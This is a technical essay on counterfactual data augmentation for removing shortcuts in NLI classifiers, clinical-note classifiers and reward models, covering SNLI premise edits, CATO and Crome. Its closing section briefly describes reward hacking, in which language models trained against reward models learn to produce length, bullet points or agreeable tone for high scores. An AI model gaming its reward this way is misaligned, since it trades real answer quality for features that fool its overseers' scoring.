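For training, Román Jaimes sampled SNLI examples that contain one of the 20 highest-scoring phrases. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini received the premise, the hypothesis and a new label, with instructions to change as few words of the premise as possible and leave the hypothesis alone. Entailments became contradictions and contradictions became entailments. Half of the neutral examples became entailments and the other half contradictions. In one pair, shown here with a shortened premise, the rewriter added a single word:

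| | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A man standing in front of a class. | A tall human standing. | neutral |
| Edited | A tall man standing in front of a class. | A tall human standing. | entailment |

In SNLI's training data, all 587 hypotheses with "tall human" are neutral, because workers often invented a height that the caption did not mention. Editing the premise changes the label but not the hypothesis, so the classifier also trains on "tall human" with another label. Every other cue in the hypothesis also appears with both labels, including cues that nobody has listed.

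The edits can still introduce telltale words into the premises. Based on an analysis with simplifying assumptions, Gardner and colleagues advise that edits to any given word should change the label about half the time, but here every edit changes it. If the rewriter often adds *inside* to make "The boys are outside" false, *inside* may become a cue for contradiction. Under the prompt, the rewriter must also confirm the hypothesis's details explicitly when the target is entailment. This probably increases word overlap between premise and hypothesis in the new entailments, and HANS tests whether models use such overlap as a shortcut.

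Two models, GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked whether each edit was small and natural and whether the new label was right. Román Jaimes kept an edit only if both models accepted it. GPT-5 mini had also written the edits, so only Gemini's check was independent. He also checked the edited test examples by hand but doesn't report an error rate.

### Fine-tuning on the pairs

The accepted edits and their originals make up 29,262 training examples, half edits and half originals. Román Jaimes further trained an ELECTRA-Small classifier, already trained on all of SNLI, in two ways. One used only these contrast pairs. The other, which he calls dynamic balanced sampling, added a new random sample of 29,262 ordinary SNLI examples in each of three epochs, or passes through the data.

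His contrast test pairs each of 468 examples from SNLI's validation set with an edited copy. Its main measure is consistency, the share of pairs in which the classifier labels both examples correctly. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Training | Accuracy, original SNLI | Accuracy, contrast test | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| Then contrast pairs alone | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
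| Then contrast pairs and new SNLI samples | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

Consistency rose by 17.5 points, or about 82 more pairs, which is far too many to be chance. Given the accuracy figures, the first classifier must have got exactly one member right in about 36% of pairs and neither in under 1%. A classifier that relied on the hypothesis would produce this pattern, because it would ignore the edit and give both versions the same answer. But wrong labels on edited copies would produce the same pattern, so the 36% may include some errors in the data.

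### The cost of distribution shift

Training on the contrast pairs alone lowered the score on ordinary SNLI by 5.3 points, and the drop grew steadily as Román Jaimes added more pairs. He describes this as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier when training continues on different data. The distribution had changed, although the task was the same and half of the examples were unaltered SNLI pairs. The hypotheses all contained one of a few phrases, a language model had edited half of the premises, and only one sixth of the labels were neutral, compared with a third in SNLI.

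The shortage of neutral labels may explain much of the loss in accuracy, because a classifier trained on few neutral pairs will miss some in the ordinary test. Accuracy for each label would show whether this happened, but Román Jaimes reports only overall accuracy.

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) had already named a difference in label distribution as one possible cause of such losses. They trained two NLI models on MNLI and then fine-tuned them on a few examples from various challenge sets. With 100 examples from the negation stress test that Huang and colleagues also used, one model closed over 90% of the gap between its scores on the challenge set and on ordinary MNLI, without losing accuracy on the latter. On a set that tests reasoning with numbers, both models closed the whole gap but did much worse on ordinary MNLI. About a third of that set's examples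 had "more than" or "less than" in the hypothesis, and 95% of those were neutral, so the models had probably learned this pattern rather than arithmetic.

A model that improves on the challenge set but gets worse on ordinary data may have learned quirks of the new examples. Training only on Román Jaimes's contrast pairs produced this combination of gain and loss. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports the same combination for inference over tables, where fine-tuning on counterfactual examples improved results on the counterfactual test but lowered accuracy on the original examples.

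Training on generated data doesn't always lower accuracy on ordinary SNLI. In *Learning What to Fail On*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write new hypotheses, and kept those that a RoBERTa classifier got wrong but that all three judges gave the intended label. Further training on a selection of these examples alone raised the classifier's accuracy on ordinary SNLI from 88.5% to 90.5%, and mixing in original data raised it to 92.6%. The starting score was low, since Wu and colleagues got 90.5% with the older BERT, so some of the gain may come from more training. But the generator was given equal numbers of sample pairs for each of the three labels, and the new hypotheses were not restricted to a few telltale phrases.

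### How much original data to mix in

Adding original data reduced Román Jaimes's loss from 5.3 points to 1.0 without lowering consistency. Half of each epoch's data came from the new SNLI samples, which may be more than necessary. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned language models of five sizes on text from 12 domains, and found that 1% of pretraining data in the mixture was enough to prevent forgetting. They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on its pretraining data and fitted this formula to it:

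rise in loss = A·D^β / [(1 + Bp)N]^α + E

D is the amount of fine-tuning text, N is the number of parameters in the model, and p is the share of pretraining data in the mixture. The other letters are constants fitted for each domain. In the formula, mixing in pretraining data has the same effect as enlarging the model by a factor of 1 + Bp. For mathematics problems, which differ greatly from the pretraining text, B is 9,135, so a 1% share is equivalent to making the model 92 times as large. For Wikipedia, which is much closer to the pretraining text, B is 287, and the same 1% share gives a factor of about 4.

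These models predicted the next word, so the 1% figure may not hold for a classifier such as ELECTRA. Román Jaimes did not test any other percentage. He also did not compare the changing samples with a fixed sample of the same size, so his experiment supports mixing in original data but does not show that the sample has to change every epoch.

He also lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶. This change should also limit forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a low rate in fine-tuning reduces forgetting but requires more steps, while mixing in old data prevents it even at a high rate. Román Jaimes lists only one rate for fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on the contrast pairs apparently lowered the model's score by 5.3 points even at the low rate.

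Mixing old data into fine-tuning can also help with the new task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that adding general text made instruction-following data as useful as 1.87 times as much of it would be alone. Román Jaimes saw no such benefit. Accuracy on the contrast test was nearly the same with and without the SNLI samples.

The original data brings the shortcut back, as Joshi and He's linear model predicts. A random sample of 29,262 SNLI examples contains about 95 hypotheses with "nobody is", all labeled contradiction. But in this experiment the contrast pairs outweighed that cue.

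### What "nobody is" still reveals

Román Jaimes reports that the probability of contradiction given "nobody is" fell from 1.00 to 0.50 in his contrast test. The phrase still has predictive power because it rules out neutral, one of SNLI's three labels. His conclusion that the phrase has lost that power would be true if there were only two labels.

The contrast test is 41.7% entailment, 41.7% contradiction and 16.7% neutral, so the uncertainty about the label is 1.48 bits. The phrase "nobody is" leaves two equally likely labels, which reduces the uncertainty to 1 bit, an information gain of 0.48 bits.

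Cues for neutral remain more predictive of their original label than other cues. Under the rules for choosing new labels, a hypothesis with "tall human" is neutral half the time, and an entailment or a contradiction a quarter of the time each. Neutral is still the best guess for these hypotheses, and is three times as likely as in the test overall. The published table of neutralised cues lists only phrases that had predicted contradiction.

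The hypothesis-only classifier scored 49.3%. Román Jaimes considers this close to the 41.7% baseline of always choosing one of the two most common labels. But every hypothesis occurs twice with two different labels, so no classifier that ignores the premise can score above 50%, and 49.3% is almost that maximum. The classifier's consistency was necessarily zero, which is better evidence that a hypothesis alone cannot solve a pair.

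Writing two edits for each original, one for each other label, would close the gap. Every hypothesis would then occur once with each label, so the phrase would not help predict the label. This would also restore neutral to a third of the data, which might reduce the loss on ordinary SNLI. Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers edited their SNLI premises this way. The prompt for GPT-5 mini already includes instructions for neutral targets, though the procedure never assigns one.

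### When the premise describes the whole scene

Whether an edited label is right depends on how much a reader may infer from what the premise leaves out. The judges are prompted to assume that any person, object or animal the premise does not mention is absent from the scene. For example, the premise "A boy beside a large pool" would ordinarily make the hypothesis "Nobody is in a pool" neutral, because someone else could be in the pool. Under the judges' assumption, the boy is the only person there, so the label is entailment.

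Román Jaimes justifies the assumption on the grounds that SNLI's premises came from photo captions, which he takes to mention everything important in the scene. But captions leave out a lot. If an SNLI worker wrote a neutral hypothesis by adding a dog to a caption about a man on a bench, the judges would label the hypothesis a contradiction. The assumption covers only what is present in the scene, so a person's height or motives can still be unknown, and "A tall human standing" remains neutral until the premise mentions height.

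The rewriter worked under a different rule from the judges. Its prompt told it to assume a single visual scene but not an exhaustive description, and to count a pair as a contradiction only if the premise makes the hypothesis physically impossible. An edit that doesn't meet this standard could still pass the judges. Results from DISCO suggest that such edits are common. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-3 to try to turn entailments into contradictions, crowd workers judged 78.5% of the results to be contradictions and another 19% to be neutral. Judges who assume an exhaustive premise might have accepted many of that 19% as contradictions.

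The training mixture therefore combines two labeling standards, because the original pairs follow the crowd workers' reading while the edited pairs need only satisfy the judges. A classifier that learns the judges' standard will label fewer pairs neutral. This would lower its score on ordinary SNLI and raise it on the contrast test, where the same judges approved the edits.

### Testing on pairs from another source

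The contrast test uses the same rewriter, prompts, judges and cue ranking as the training pairs. Gardner and colleagues suggest using different editing processes for training and test data, so that a model can't benefit from editing habits the two share. Chen and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. They measured the consistency, in percent, of their RoBERTa-large classifiers on pairs edited by people and on pairs edited by GPT-3.

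| Edits added to training | Pairs edited by people | Pairs edited by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 51.1 |
| Human edits | 63.6 | 54.1 |
| DISCO's GPT-3 edits | 64.1 | 60.3 |

DISCO's edits raised consistency by 9.2 points on the pairs from GPT-3 and by 5.0 on those from people. Human edits raised it more on the human pairs. Part of Román Jaimes's 17.5-point gain may likewise come from familiarity with GPT-5 mini's edits. Testing on the human-edited SNLI pairs would check this directly, since they measure the same skill and a different editor wrote them.

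Other challenge sets would test for side effects. *How to Improve the Robustness of Closed-Source Models on NLI* (2025) notes that training against one bias can increase a model's reliance on others, and this may have happened with Wu and colleagues' data. When Chen and colleagues added that data to SNLI and trained RoBERTa-large on it, accuracy rose from 78.5% to 80.0% on a hard subset of MNLI but fell from 73.1% to 68.3% on HANS. Testing on HANS would show whether GPT-5 mini's tendency to confirm details has strengthened the overlap shortcut. The negation stress test would show whether the classifier can now handle negation in neutral pairs, which the contrast pairs did not require it to learn.

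## Rewriting clinical notes and reviews in another writer's style

Román Jaimes targeted phrases that a script can count. A writer's style is harder to isolate because it affects vocabulary, grammar, length and layout. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* describes CATO, a method that rewrites hospital notes in other caregivers' styles and uses patients' records to avoid inventing facts. Its developers also derive a bound that relates the quality of the rewrites to the error of a classifier trained on them.

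### How a caregiver's style comes to predict a diagnosis

Hospitals often send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers. A classifier that detects those conditions in clinical notes can therefore score better by recognising who wrote the note. Patterson (2024), in *Using large language models to accurately analyze doctors' notes*, adds that doctors who treat similar patients tend to use the same headings and tables, which can act like the hospital boilerplate Feder and colleagues described.

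CATO's developers describe the problem with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, had used the same graph for shortcuts in general. It has four variables:

- Y is the label, here the patient's condition.
- C is the caregiver who wrote the note.
- X* is everything in the note that bears on the condition and does not depend on who wrote it.
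- X is the note itself.

Arrows run from Y to X*, and from both X* and C to X. Neither Y nor C causes the other, but they are correlated through something else, such as the hospital's rule for assigning patients. Under the model's assumptions, this correlation can change in any way between training and use while everything else stays the same, and a perfect reader could recover X* from the note.

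On unconfounded data, where condition (Y) and caregiver (C) are unrelated, the best classifier would use only X*. Makar and colleagues proved that this classifier has the same error however strongly Y and C are correlated. The aim is therefore to find this classifier even though the training data are confounded.

The graph does not fit every clinical task. If the label is whether a patient returns to hospital within 30 days, the caregiver's treatment can affect the label directly, so the caregiver's identity would be a valid predictor.

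### The augmented risk

Suppose that each of the K caregivers had written a note about each of the N patients. The augmented risk is a classifier's average loss over all these notes:

R_aug(h) = (1/NK) Σᵢ Σ_c ℓ(h(x̂ᵢ(c)), yᵢ)

Here x̂ᵢ(c) is an estimate of the note caregiver c would have written about patient i, yᵢ is the patient's label, and ℓ is the loss of classifier h on the note. When c is the caregiver who wrote the original note, x̂ᵢ(c) is that note. If all the estimates were exact, the expected augmented risk would equal the risk on unconfounded data.

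Suppose Dr. Adams wrote 490 of 500 notes about patients with heart failure and 10 of 500 notes about patients without it, and Dr. Beth wrote the rest. Adding a copy of each note rewritten in the other doctor's style gives 500 notes for each combination of style and diagnosis, so style no longer predicts whether a patient has heart failure.

MIMIC-III, the hospital dataset that CATO's developers used for training, contains over 2 million notes by about 3,500 professionals. Rewriting every note in every professional's style would be impractical because each note would need thousands of versions, so the developers generated counterfactuals only for selected patients and added them to the original data.

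### How a style rewrite can invent a blood pressure reading

In Patterson's article, Yoav Wald, one of CATO's developers, described the request given to the language model as, "How would this note look had Dr. Beth written it?" The request is risky if Dr. Beth's notes differ from other people's in content as well as style. The developers imagine a caregiver who mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the reading, while a colleague rarely records it. A model given only the first caregiver's notes may treat the readings as part of her style and add false ones to the colleague's notes. If the classifier's task is to detect high blood pressure, the rewritten note then contradicts the note's label.

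CATO guards against this with auxiliary data, such as vital signs, lab results and medications, which are needed only during training. When the rewriter imitates Dr. Beth, it works from notes she wrote about patients with similar records. If those patients had normal blood pressure, the readings in her notes are normal too.

This works under an assumption that causal inference calls strong ignorability. Among patients with the same record m, the choice of caregiver must be unrelated to what any given caregiver would have written. The distribution of Dr. Beth's notes about all patients is then

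P(X(c)) = Σₘ P(X | C = c, M = m) P(M = m).

The formula weights her notes about each kind of patient by how common that kind is in the whole hospital. It fails if she gets the sicker of two patients whose records look the same, because her notes then reflect a difference that is not in M.

The clinician being imitated must also have treated some patients of each kind. CATO matches on M, which includes the label, so a rewriter imitating Dr. Adams on patients without heart failure has only his 10 notes on such patients to work from. If he had written none, there would be no match. Rewriting with this way of matching can add examples of a rare combination of style and label only if the data already contains some.

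### Editing vectors and editing text

CATO has two versions, and only one of them rewrites text. Version A edits a language model's numerical representation of a note. It adapts difference-in-differences, a method that economists use to estimate the effect of a policy by comparing how two groups change over time. The comparison here is between a patient's last progress note, written during the stay, and the discharge summary written at the end:

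1. A language model turns each note into a vector.
2. For patient i, the method finds a patient j with the same initial caregiver, similar medications and similar lab results, but whose discharge summary Dr. Beth wrote.
3. It subtracts the vector of j's progress note from the vector of j's discharge summary.
4. It adds the difference to the vector of i's progress note.

In an invented example with two-number vectors, j's progress note is (3, 1) and Dr. Beth's discharge summary is (4, 5). The difference is (1, 4). Adding that to i's progress note, (2, 1), gives (3, 5) as the estimated summary by Dr. Beth.

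The method assumes that matched patients would show the same change if the same caregiver wrote their summaries. But the difference between patient j's two notes also reflects whatever happened to j between them. If j developed an infection that the matching did not capture, the calculation would add traces of that infection to i's vector. Nobody could spot the error by reading the result, because it is a vector and not text.

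Version B uses a language model to rewrite the original in the target writer's style. The prompt contains the original and several matched examples by that writer.

### Results from edited vectors

The main clinical results come from version A, so they are not evidence about rewritten notes. CATO's developers trained PubMedBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text, on MIMIC-III, which comes from one Boston hospital, and tested it on notes from other institutions. In a task of finding medical conditions, CATO raised precision (the share of the model's findings that are correct) by more than 7 points and recall (the share of true conditions that it finds) by more than 8, averaged over five runs.

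Reweighting and three training penalties also helped at the other institutions, but less. Naive augmentation, in which a language model writes more examples without matching, helped least. On notes from the original hospital, only naive augmentation improved the results, and only slightly. The developers found similar results in a second task, which was to divide notes into sections without using the headings.

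In a third task, the model had to find personal details left in notes after names, dates and other known identifiers were removed. On outside notes, CATO raised F1 from 66.9 to 71.9, while reweighting reached 70.0. Almost all of CATO's gain came from precision, as recall hardly changed. It is unclear whether this experiment used text or vectors.

These tests are harder than the case the theory covers, in which the K caregivers stay the same and their correlation with conditions changes. Another hospital has caregivers whose styles are not in the training data. The gains suggest that training on several styles also helps with unfamiliar ones, but no theorem in the paper guarantees this.

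### Results from rewritten reviews

CATO's developers tested version B on restaurant reviews from OpenTable. A simple word-count classifier predicted whether the reviewer gave at least three stars out of five. The shortcut was whether the review expressed an opinion about the food, and the developers selected reviews so that this feature had a correlation of 0.72 with the rating. GPT-4 then rewrote the reviews, using matched examples that differed in whether they mentioned food. The table gives accuracy on the original dataset and on the version with the planted correlation.

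| Training data | Original dataset | Planted correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Reweighting | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Naive augmentation | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Conditional augmentation | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| CATO | 0.84 | 0.75 |

In naive augmentation, GPT-4 rewrote a review in the style of another chosen at random. In conditional augmentation, the other review had to have the same ratings, but the two did not have to differ in whether they mentioned food. The five-point gap between conditional augmentation and CATO could show the value of targeting the shortcut, but CATO also added more rewrites (2,537 against 926), which may explain part of the gap. The test set had at most 755 reviews, so the two-point loss from naive augmentation could easily be chance.

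Adding an opinion about food also changes more than a review's style. If the review does not mention the food, the rewriter has to invent the opinion, just as it might invent a blood pressure reading. Matching on the reviewer's food rating at least gives GPT-4 a basis for making the opinion good or bad.

The published example prompt asks GPT-4 to give the original review the same score as the comparison review, and does not ask for a change in style or length. The original label therefore fits the rewrite only if both reviews have the same overall rating, as the matching requires. If the ratings differed, the prompt would produce a rewrite with the comparison review's rating but the original review's label.

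### Clinical facts that disappear

CATO's developers also published a style rewrite of an invented discharge summary, because privacy rules prevent them from sharing real ones. The original describes a 58-year-old man with a history of hypertension who came in with fever, cough and shortness of breath, and whose chest X-ray showed infiltrates in both lungs. GPT-4's version describes a middle-aged man with a fever and a cough, and omits the hypertension and the X-ray findings. It keeps the diagnosis of pneumonia, so it would be harmless in training data for a pneumonia classifier, but it would add label noise for a hypertension classifier. The developers describe the new note as more concise and less detailed, and judged the quality of such rewrites satisfactory.

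In *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration*, Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They had small language models rewrite MIMIC-III notes and used other models to extract the medical terms before and after. In one prompt, they asked for a plain rephrasing that kept the medical information. In a second, they asked only for a change in writing style. They call the second prompt CATO but do not mention matched examples, so it tests the style request without that safeguard.

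In their own method, a small medical model first lists the terms in the note, and a third prompt tells the rewriter to preserve them. The table gives the terms kept and the terms added in 300 notes, each as a percentage of the number in the original. The last two columns count medical concepts, so a synonym for the original term counts as kept.

| Prompt | Terms kept | Terms added | Concepts kept | Concepts added |
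|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rephrasing | 51 | 59 | 56 | 29 |
| Style only | 47 | 62 | 72 | 38 |
| List of terms to preserve | 79 | 33 | 73 | 26 |

The style prompt lost more than half the terms but only 28% of the concepts, so it had replaced many of the missing terms with synonyms. The list kept hardly more concepts than the style prompt, and its clearer advantage was that it added fewer new ones. Three nurses also marked the critical content in 26 discharge summaries. By their markings, the style prompt kept 67% of it and added 44%, while the list kept 74% and added 22%.

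These rewriters had at most 3 billion parameters, and larger models would probably make fewer mistakes. The figures also vary within the paper: in another table, rewrites made with the style prompt keep 62% of terms. Counting medical terms also misses other unintended changes, such as changes in tone. Researchers who study reward models estimate these changes by rewriting a text twice.

Cho and colleagues give a formula for the protection that the list provides. If the medical model finds a share r of the critical terms, the rewriter alters a listed term with probability ε and an unlisted one with probability p, then the expected share of altered terms is at most

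rε + (1 − r)p.

With r = 0.8, ε = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the share falls from 50% without a list to 18% with one. The formula covers facts that the rewriter loses or changes, but it does not limit how many facts the rewriter invents, which was the danger in the blood pressure example. The list can also miss important sentences that contain no medical term.

Errors in the rewrites did not always harm the classifiers, which also trained on the original notes. BERT's accuracy at predicting readmission rose from 72.1% to 73.0% with the style prompt and to 75.7% with the list. Qwen-3 also predicted readmission better with the style prompt, but its estimates of the length of stay got slightly worse. These tests used other notes from MIMIC-III, so they measure how the rewrites affected ordinary accuracy, not reliance on style.

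### A bound on the cost of bad rewrites

Lemma 2 in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* limits how far a classifier's error on unconfounded data can exceed its error on the augmented training set. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data,

R_⊥(h) ≤ R̂_aug(h) + √(log(1/δ)/N) + (1/K) Σ_c d(rewritten_c, true_c) + λ.

The terms are as follows:

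- R_⊥(h) is the error rate of classifier h when caregiver and condition are unrelated.
- R̂_aug(h) is its error rate on the augmented training set.
- √(log(1/δ)/N) allows for chance in which patients end up in the training set. N counts only original notes, because ten rewrites of one note add no new patients.
- d(rewritten_c, true_c) is the distance between the notes that the rewriter produces in caregiver c's style and the notes that c would really have written about the same patients. The bound averages it over all K caregivers.
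- λ reflects whether one classifier can do well on both the unconfounded data and the augmented data.

The distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If one in five of the notes that imitate Dr. Beth's style contains a phrase she would never use, the distance for her is at least 0.2. Collecting data from more patients shrinks the chance term but does not change this distance.

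Total variation also includes harmless differences. If the rewriter opened every note with a polite phrase that no caregiver uses, the distance would be 1 and the bound would guarantee nothing, even if the phrase had no effect on the classifier. The developers point out that a measure limited to differences that could affect the classifier gives a tighter bound.

The distance also does not depend on labels. If a rewriter gave every patient another patient's note, the distance could be zero, because the collection of texts would be the same. The mismatch between notes and labels would instead raise λ, which in the proof is the sum of two error rates of the best classifier for unconfounded data, one on those data and one on the augmented data. The second rate would be high.

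The paper's main text defines λ differently from the proof, as the extra error from training on imperfect rewrites, and concludes that λ is zero when the rewrites are perfect. Under the proof's definition, λ is still twice the best classifier's error when the rewrites are perfect. The proven bound is therefore looser than the main text implies, unless some classifier can do the task without errors.

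### When reweighting does better

Reweighting uses only real notes and gives each one the weight P(y)P(c)/P(y, c), which is large for rare combinations of label and caregiver. In the example of Dr. Adams and Dr. Beth, the 980 notes with common combinations get a weight of about 0.5 each, and the 20 exceptions get 25 each. Those 20 notes carry half the total weight, so the classifier depends heavily on any peculiarities they have. Makar and colleagues reduce the resulting variance by adding a penalty when the model's internal representations differ between values of the shortcut.

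The corresponding bound for reweighting is

R_⊥(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + √(2d₂ log(1/δ)/N) + d_∞ log(1/δ)/N,

where R̂_w(h) is the weighted training error, d₂ is the average squared weight and d_∞ is the largest weight. In the example, d₂ is about 12.8 and d_∞ is 25. The formula for these quantities in the CATO paper has the two distributions the wrong way round. It would give a d₂ of only 1.9 here, and would stay finite even if a combination were missing, when reweighting cannot work at all.

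The bound for reweighting has larger chance terms than the bound for rewriting, but these terms all shrink as the dataset grows, and the reweighting bound has no term for bad rewrites. The table compares the two bounds for the example, with δ = 0.05 and equal training errors.

| | 1,000 notes | 100,000 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance terms, reweighting | 0.35 | 0.028 |
| Chance term, rewriting | 0.05 | 0.005 |
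| Distance plus λ at which the bounds are equal | 0.30 | 0.023 |

With 1,000 notes, rewriting has the better guarantee even if the rewrites are quite poor. With 100,000 notes and the same correlation, it has the better guarantee only if distance and λ together stay below 0.023. A weaker correlation would also favour reweighting, because the weights would be closer to one. These guarantees are upper limits on the error, so the actual point where reweighting overtakes rewriting could be elsewhere.

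CATO's developers looked for the crossover in a simulation. Each example had 10 numbers that depended on its label (one of two) and 300 that depended on its shortcut value (one of eight). Changing the shortcut meant shifting the 300 numbers by a known amount, so the developers knew the exact counterfactual. They corrupted the counterfactuals by shifting the numbers only part of the way.

With 600 training examples and a strong correlation, augmentation beat the other methods even when the edits went only about a fifth of the way. In a second experiment, the developers varied the number of examples and used a shortcut that provided about 0.74 of a possible 1 bit of information about the label. Accuracy with corrupted edits levelled off as the data grew, while reweighting kept improving and eventually overtook the edits that went a fifth of the way. Edits that went 30% of the way reached 84.9%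 accuracy with 1,999 examples, the best result among the methods compared. A classifier that saw only the 10 useful numbers reached 93.4%.

This corruption is milder than the errors in the clinical rewrites because it leaves some of the old style in place but never changes the numbers that determine the label. A rewriter that drops a diagnosis or invents a reading damages the features that determine the label, and the simulation does not show how much of that damage augmentation can tolerate.

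### Editing the input instead of the training data

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, rewrite each new text when it arrives, without changing the training data or the trained model. An editor writes one version of the text for each value of the shortcut, the model classifies every version, and the method averages the answers. For a biography in which gender is the shortcut, the model classifies a male and a female version. Because the model is not retrained, it cannot lose what it learned earlier, the way Román Jaimes's classifier did.

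The theory uses the same causal graph as CATO, with S for the shortcut. It assumes that the user knows the shortcut and its possible values, that every combination of label and shortcut occurred in training, and that only their correlation has changed since. The editor must change only the shortcut, and the model's probabilities must match the training data.

The prediction is

f(x) = Σₛ wₛ(x) M(τ(x, s)),

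where τ(x, s) is the text edited to have shortcut value s, M is the model's probability for the label, and the weights wₛ(x) add up to 1. The best weights are P(S = s | X*), the probability in the training data that a text with this content would have shortcut value s. By the law of total probability, the weighted average is then the probability of the label given the content alone.

In one experiment, a model predicts whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal. Suppose 95% of paralegals and 5% of attorneys in the training data are women, and a biography's content alone makes it 80% likely to describe a paralegal. The model gives a 0.99 probability of paralegal for the female version of the biography and 0.17 for the male version. The best weights for averaging these predictions are 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77 for the female version and 0.23 for the male version. They give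 the correct probability of 0.80, while equal weights give 0.58.

Equal weights therefore give the wrong probability, but Matton and colleagues prove that they still rank texts in the right order. Each value s of the shortcut shifts the log-odds of the model's prediction by a fixed amount, log[P(s | Y = 1)/P(s | Y = 0)], regardless of the rest of the text. A text with stronger evidence for a label therefore gets a higher average prediction for that label under any fixed weights.

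The best weights depend on the training data, which the user may not have. Matton and colleagues estimate them from the probability that the language model assigns to each edited text. This works only if the model has learned the distribution of the training texts and if the edits are equally natural apart from the shortcut. Their full method, Select-CTTA, runs three checks on unlabelled test data. It uses equal weights if the shortcut hardly affects the classifier's answers, if one version usually gets nearly all the weight, or if the estimated weights do not rise and fall with the answers as they should.

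They fine-tuned six open models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, on data with a strong shortcut, then tested them on data where the shortcut's correlation with the label was reversed. Training covered either all the words of each example or only the answer. The second task was to grade solutions to mathematics problems, with a sentence such as "I think this solution is correct" as the shortcut. The table gives AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

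| Task and training | Unedited input | Select-CTTA | Fine-tuned on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, all words | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Mathematics, answer only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Biographies, all words | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Biographies, answer only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

On biographies, editing the input did about as well as fine-tuning on balanced data. The source had only 173 training biographies of male paralegals, so the balanced set also included biographies whose gender Claude Opus had changed. The result is therefore close to a direct comparison between editing test inputs and editing training data. In mathematics, Select-CTTA beat balanced fine-tuning when training covered all the words, but answer-only training scored 0.791 and would be the better choice for someone able to retrain. Select-CTTA also helped models without any fine-tuning, raising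 AUROC from 0.113 to 0.609 in mathematics and from 0.762 to 0.792 on biographies.

Removing a shortcut lowers scores if the shortcut still works. When the test data had the same correlation as the training data, the models trained on all words scored 0.961 in mathematics with unedited input and 0.725 with Select-CTTA. On biographies, the scores were 0.988 and 0.921. Fine-tuning on balanced data had a similar effect, with scores of 0.707 in mathematics and 0.958 on biographies.

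Both shortcuts were easy to edit. In the mathematics task, a script replaced the opinion sentence exactly. For the biographies, a second model judged Claude Opus's edits, and the test set included only paralegals whose biographies Claude Opus had successfully written in male, female and neutral versions. A caregiver's style is harder to edit because there is no short list of values or words to change. Editing clinical notes at test time would also require the patient's records to guard against invented facts, whereas CATO needs those records only during training.

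## Rewriting answers to train reward models

The classifiers in the earlier sections label texts, while a reward model scores a chatbot's answers. Developers use the scores to train language models or to pick the best of several answers. A reward model learns from comparisons between answers, so a shortcut here is a feature that the preferred answer usually has but that doesn't make it better. The damage can spread further than in a classifier, because a language model trained to get high scores learns to produce that feature. Researchers call this reward hacking.

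### Learning from preferred and rejected answers

Each training example contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The reward model gives the answers scores s_A and s_B, and the standard Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference into a probability:

P(A is preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

If a reward model gives two answers scores of 3 and 2, the probability that the first is preferred is σ(3 − 2), or about 73%. Training minimises −log σ(s_preferred − s_rejected), which raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's. Some reward models instead take both answers as input and predict which is preferred, without scoring each one separately.

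This loss doesn't depend on why an answer won. Thorough answers tend to be long, so a reward model can reduce its loss by scoring long answers higher. It can do the same with bullet points or a confident style. Lu, Yang and colleagues, in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, name length and an overly agreeable tone as cues that reward models often overfit to. They use a second model to reconstruct the prompt's intent from the answer, and add its error as an extra training signal, without rewriting the answers.

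### Crome's upgrades, degradations and ties

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, introduced Crome, which rewrites the answers. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) published the final version under the same title, and most of the results below come from it. Crome builds its training data in five steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a question with its two answers and lists five attributes that should decide quality for that question, such as accuracy. Crome calls these causal attributes and treats all other features as spurious.
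2. For each attribute, Gemini writes a degraded version of the preferred answer and an upgraded version of the rejected one, with instructions to leave everything else unchanged. The original beats the degraded version, and the upgraded version beats the original.
3. A language model checks that each rewrite changed its attribute significantly and changed nothing else.
4. Crome attaches pairs of answers, original or rewritten, to an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
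5. A reward model trained on the original data scores the new pairs. Crome keeps a preference pair if that model gives the right answer less than 80% probability, and a tie if the model's probability is more than 20 points from 50%.

The original data was UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference pairs, and the final training set was about 3.5 times as large. The loss has one sum for preference pairs and one for ties:

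L = −Σ log σ(s_w − s_l) − ½ Σ [log σ(s₁ − s₂) + log σ(s₂ − s₁)].

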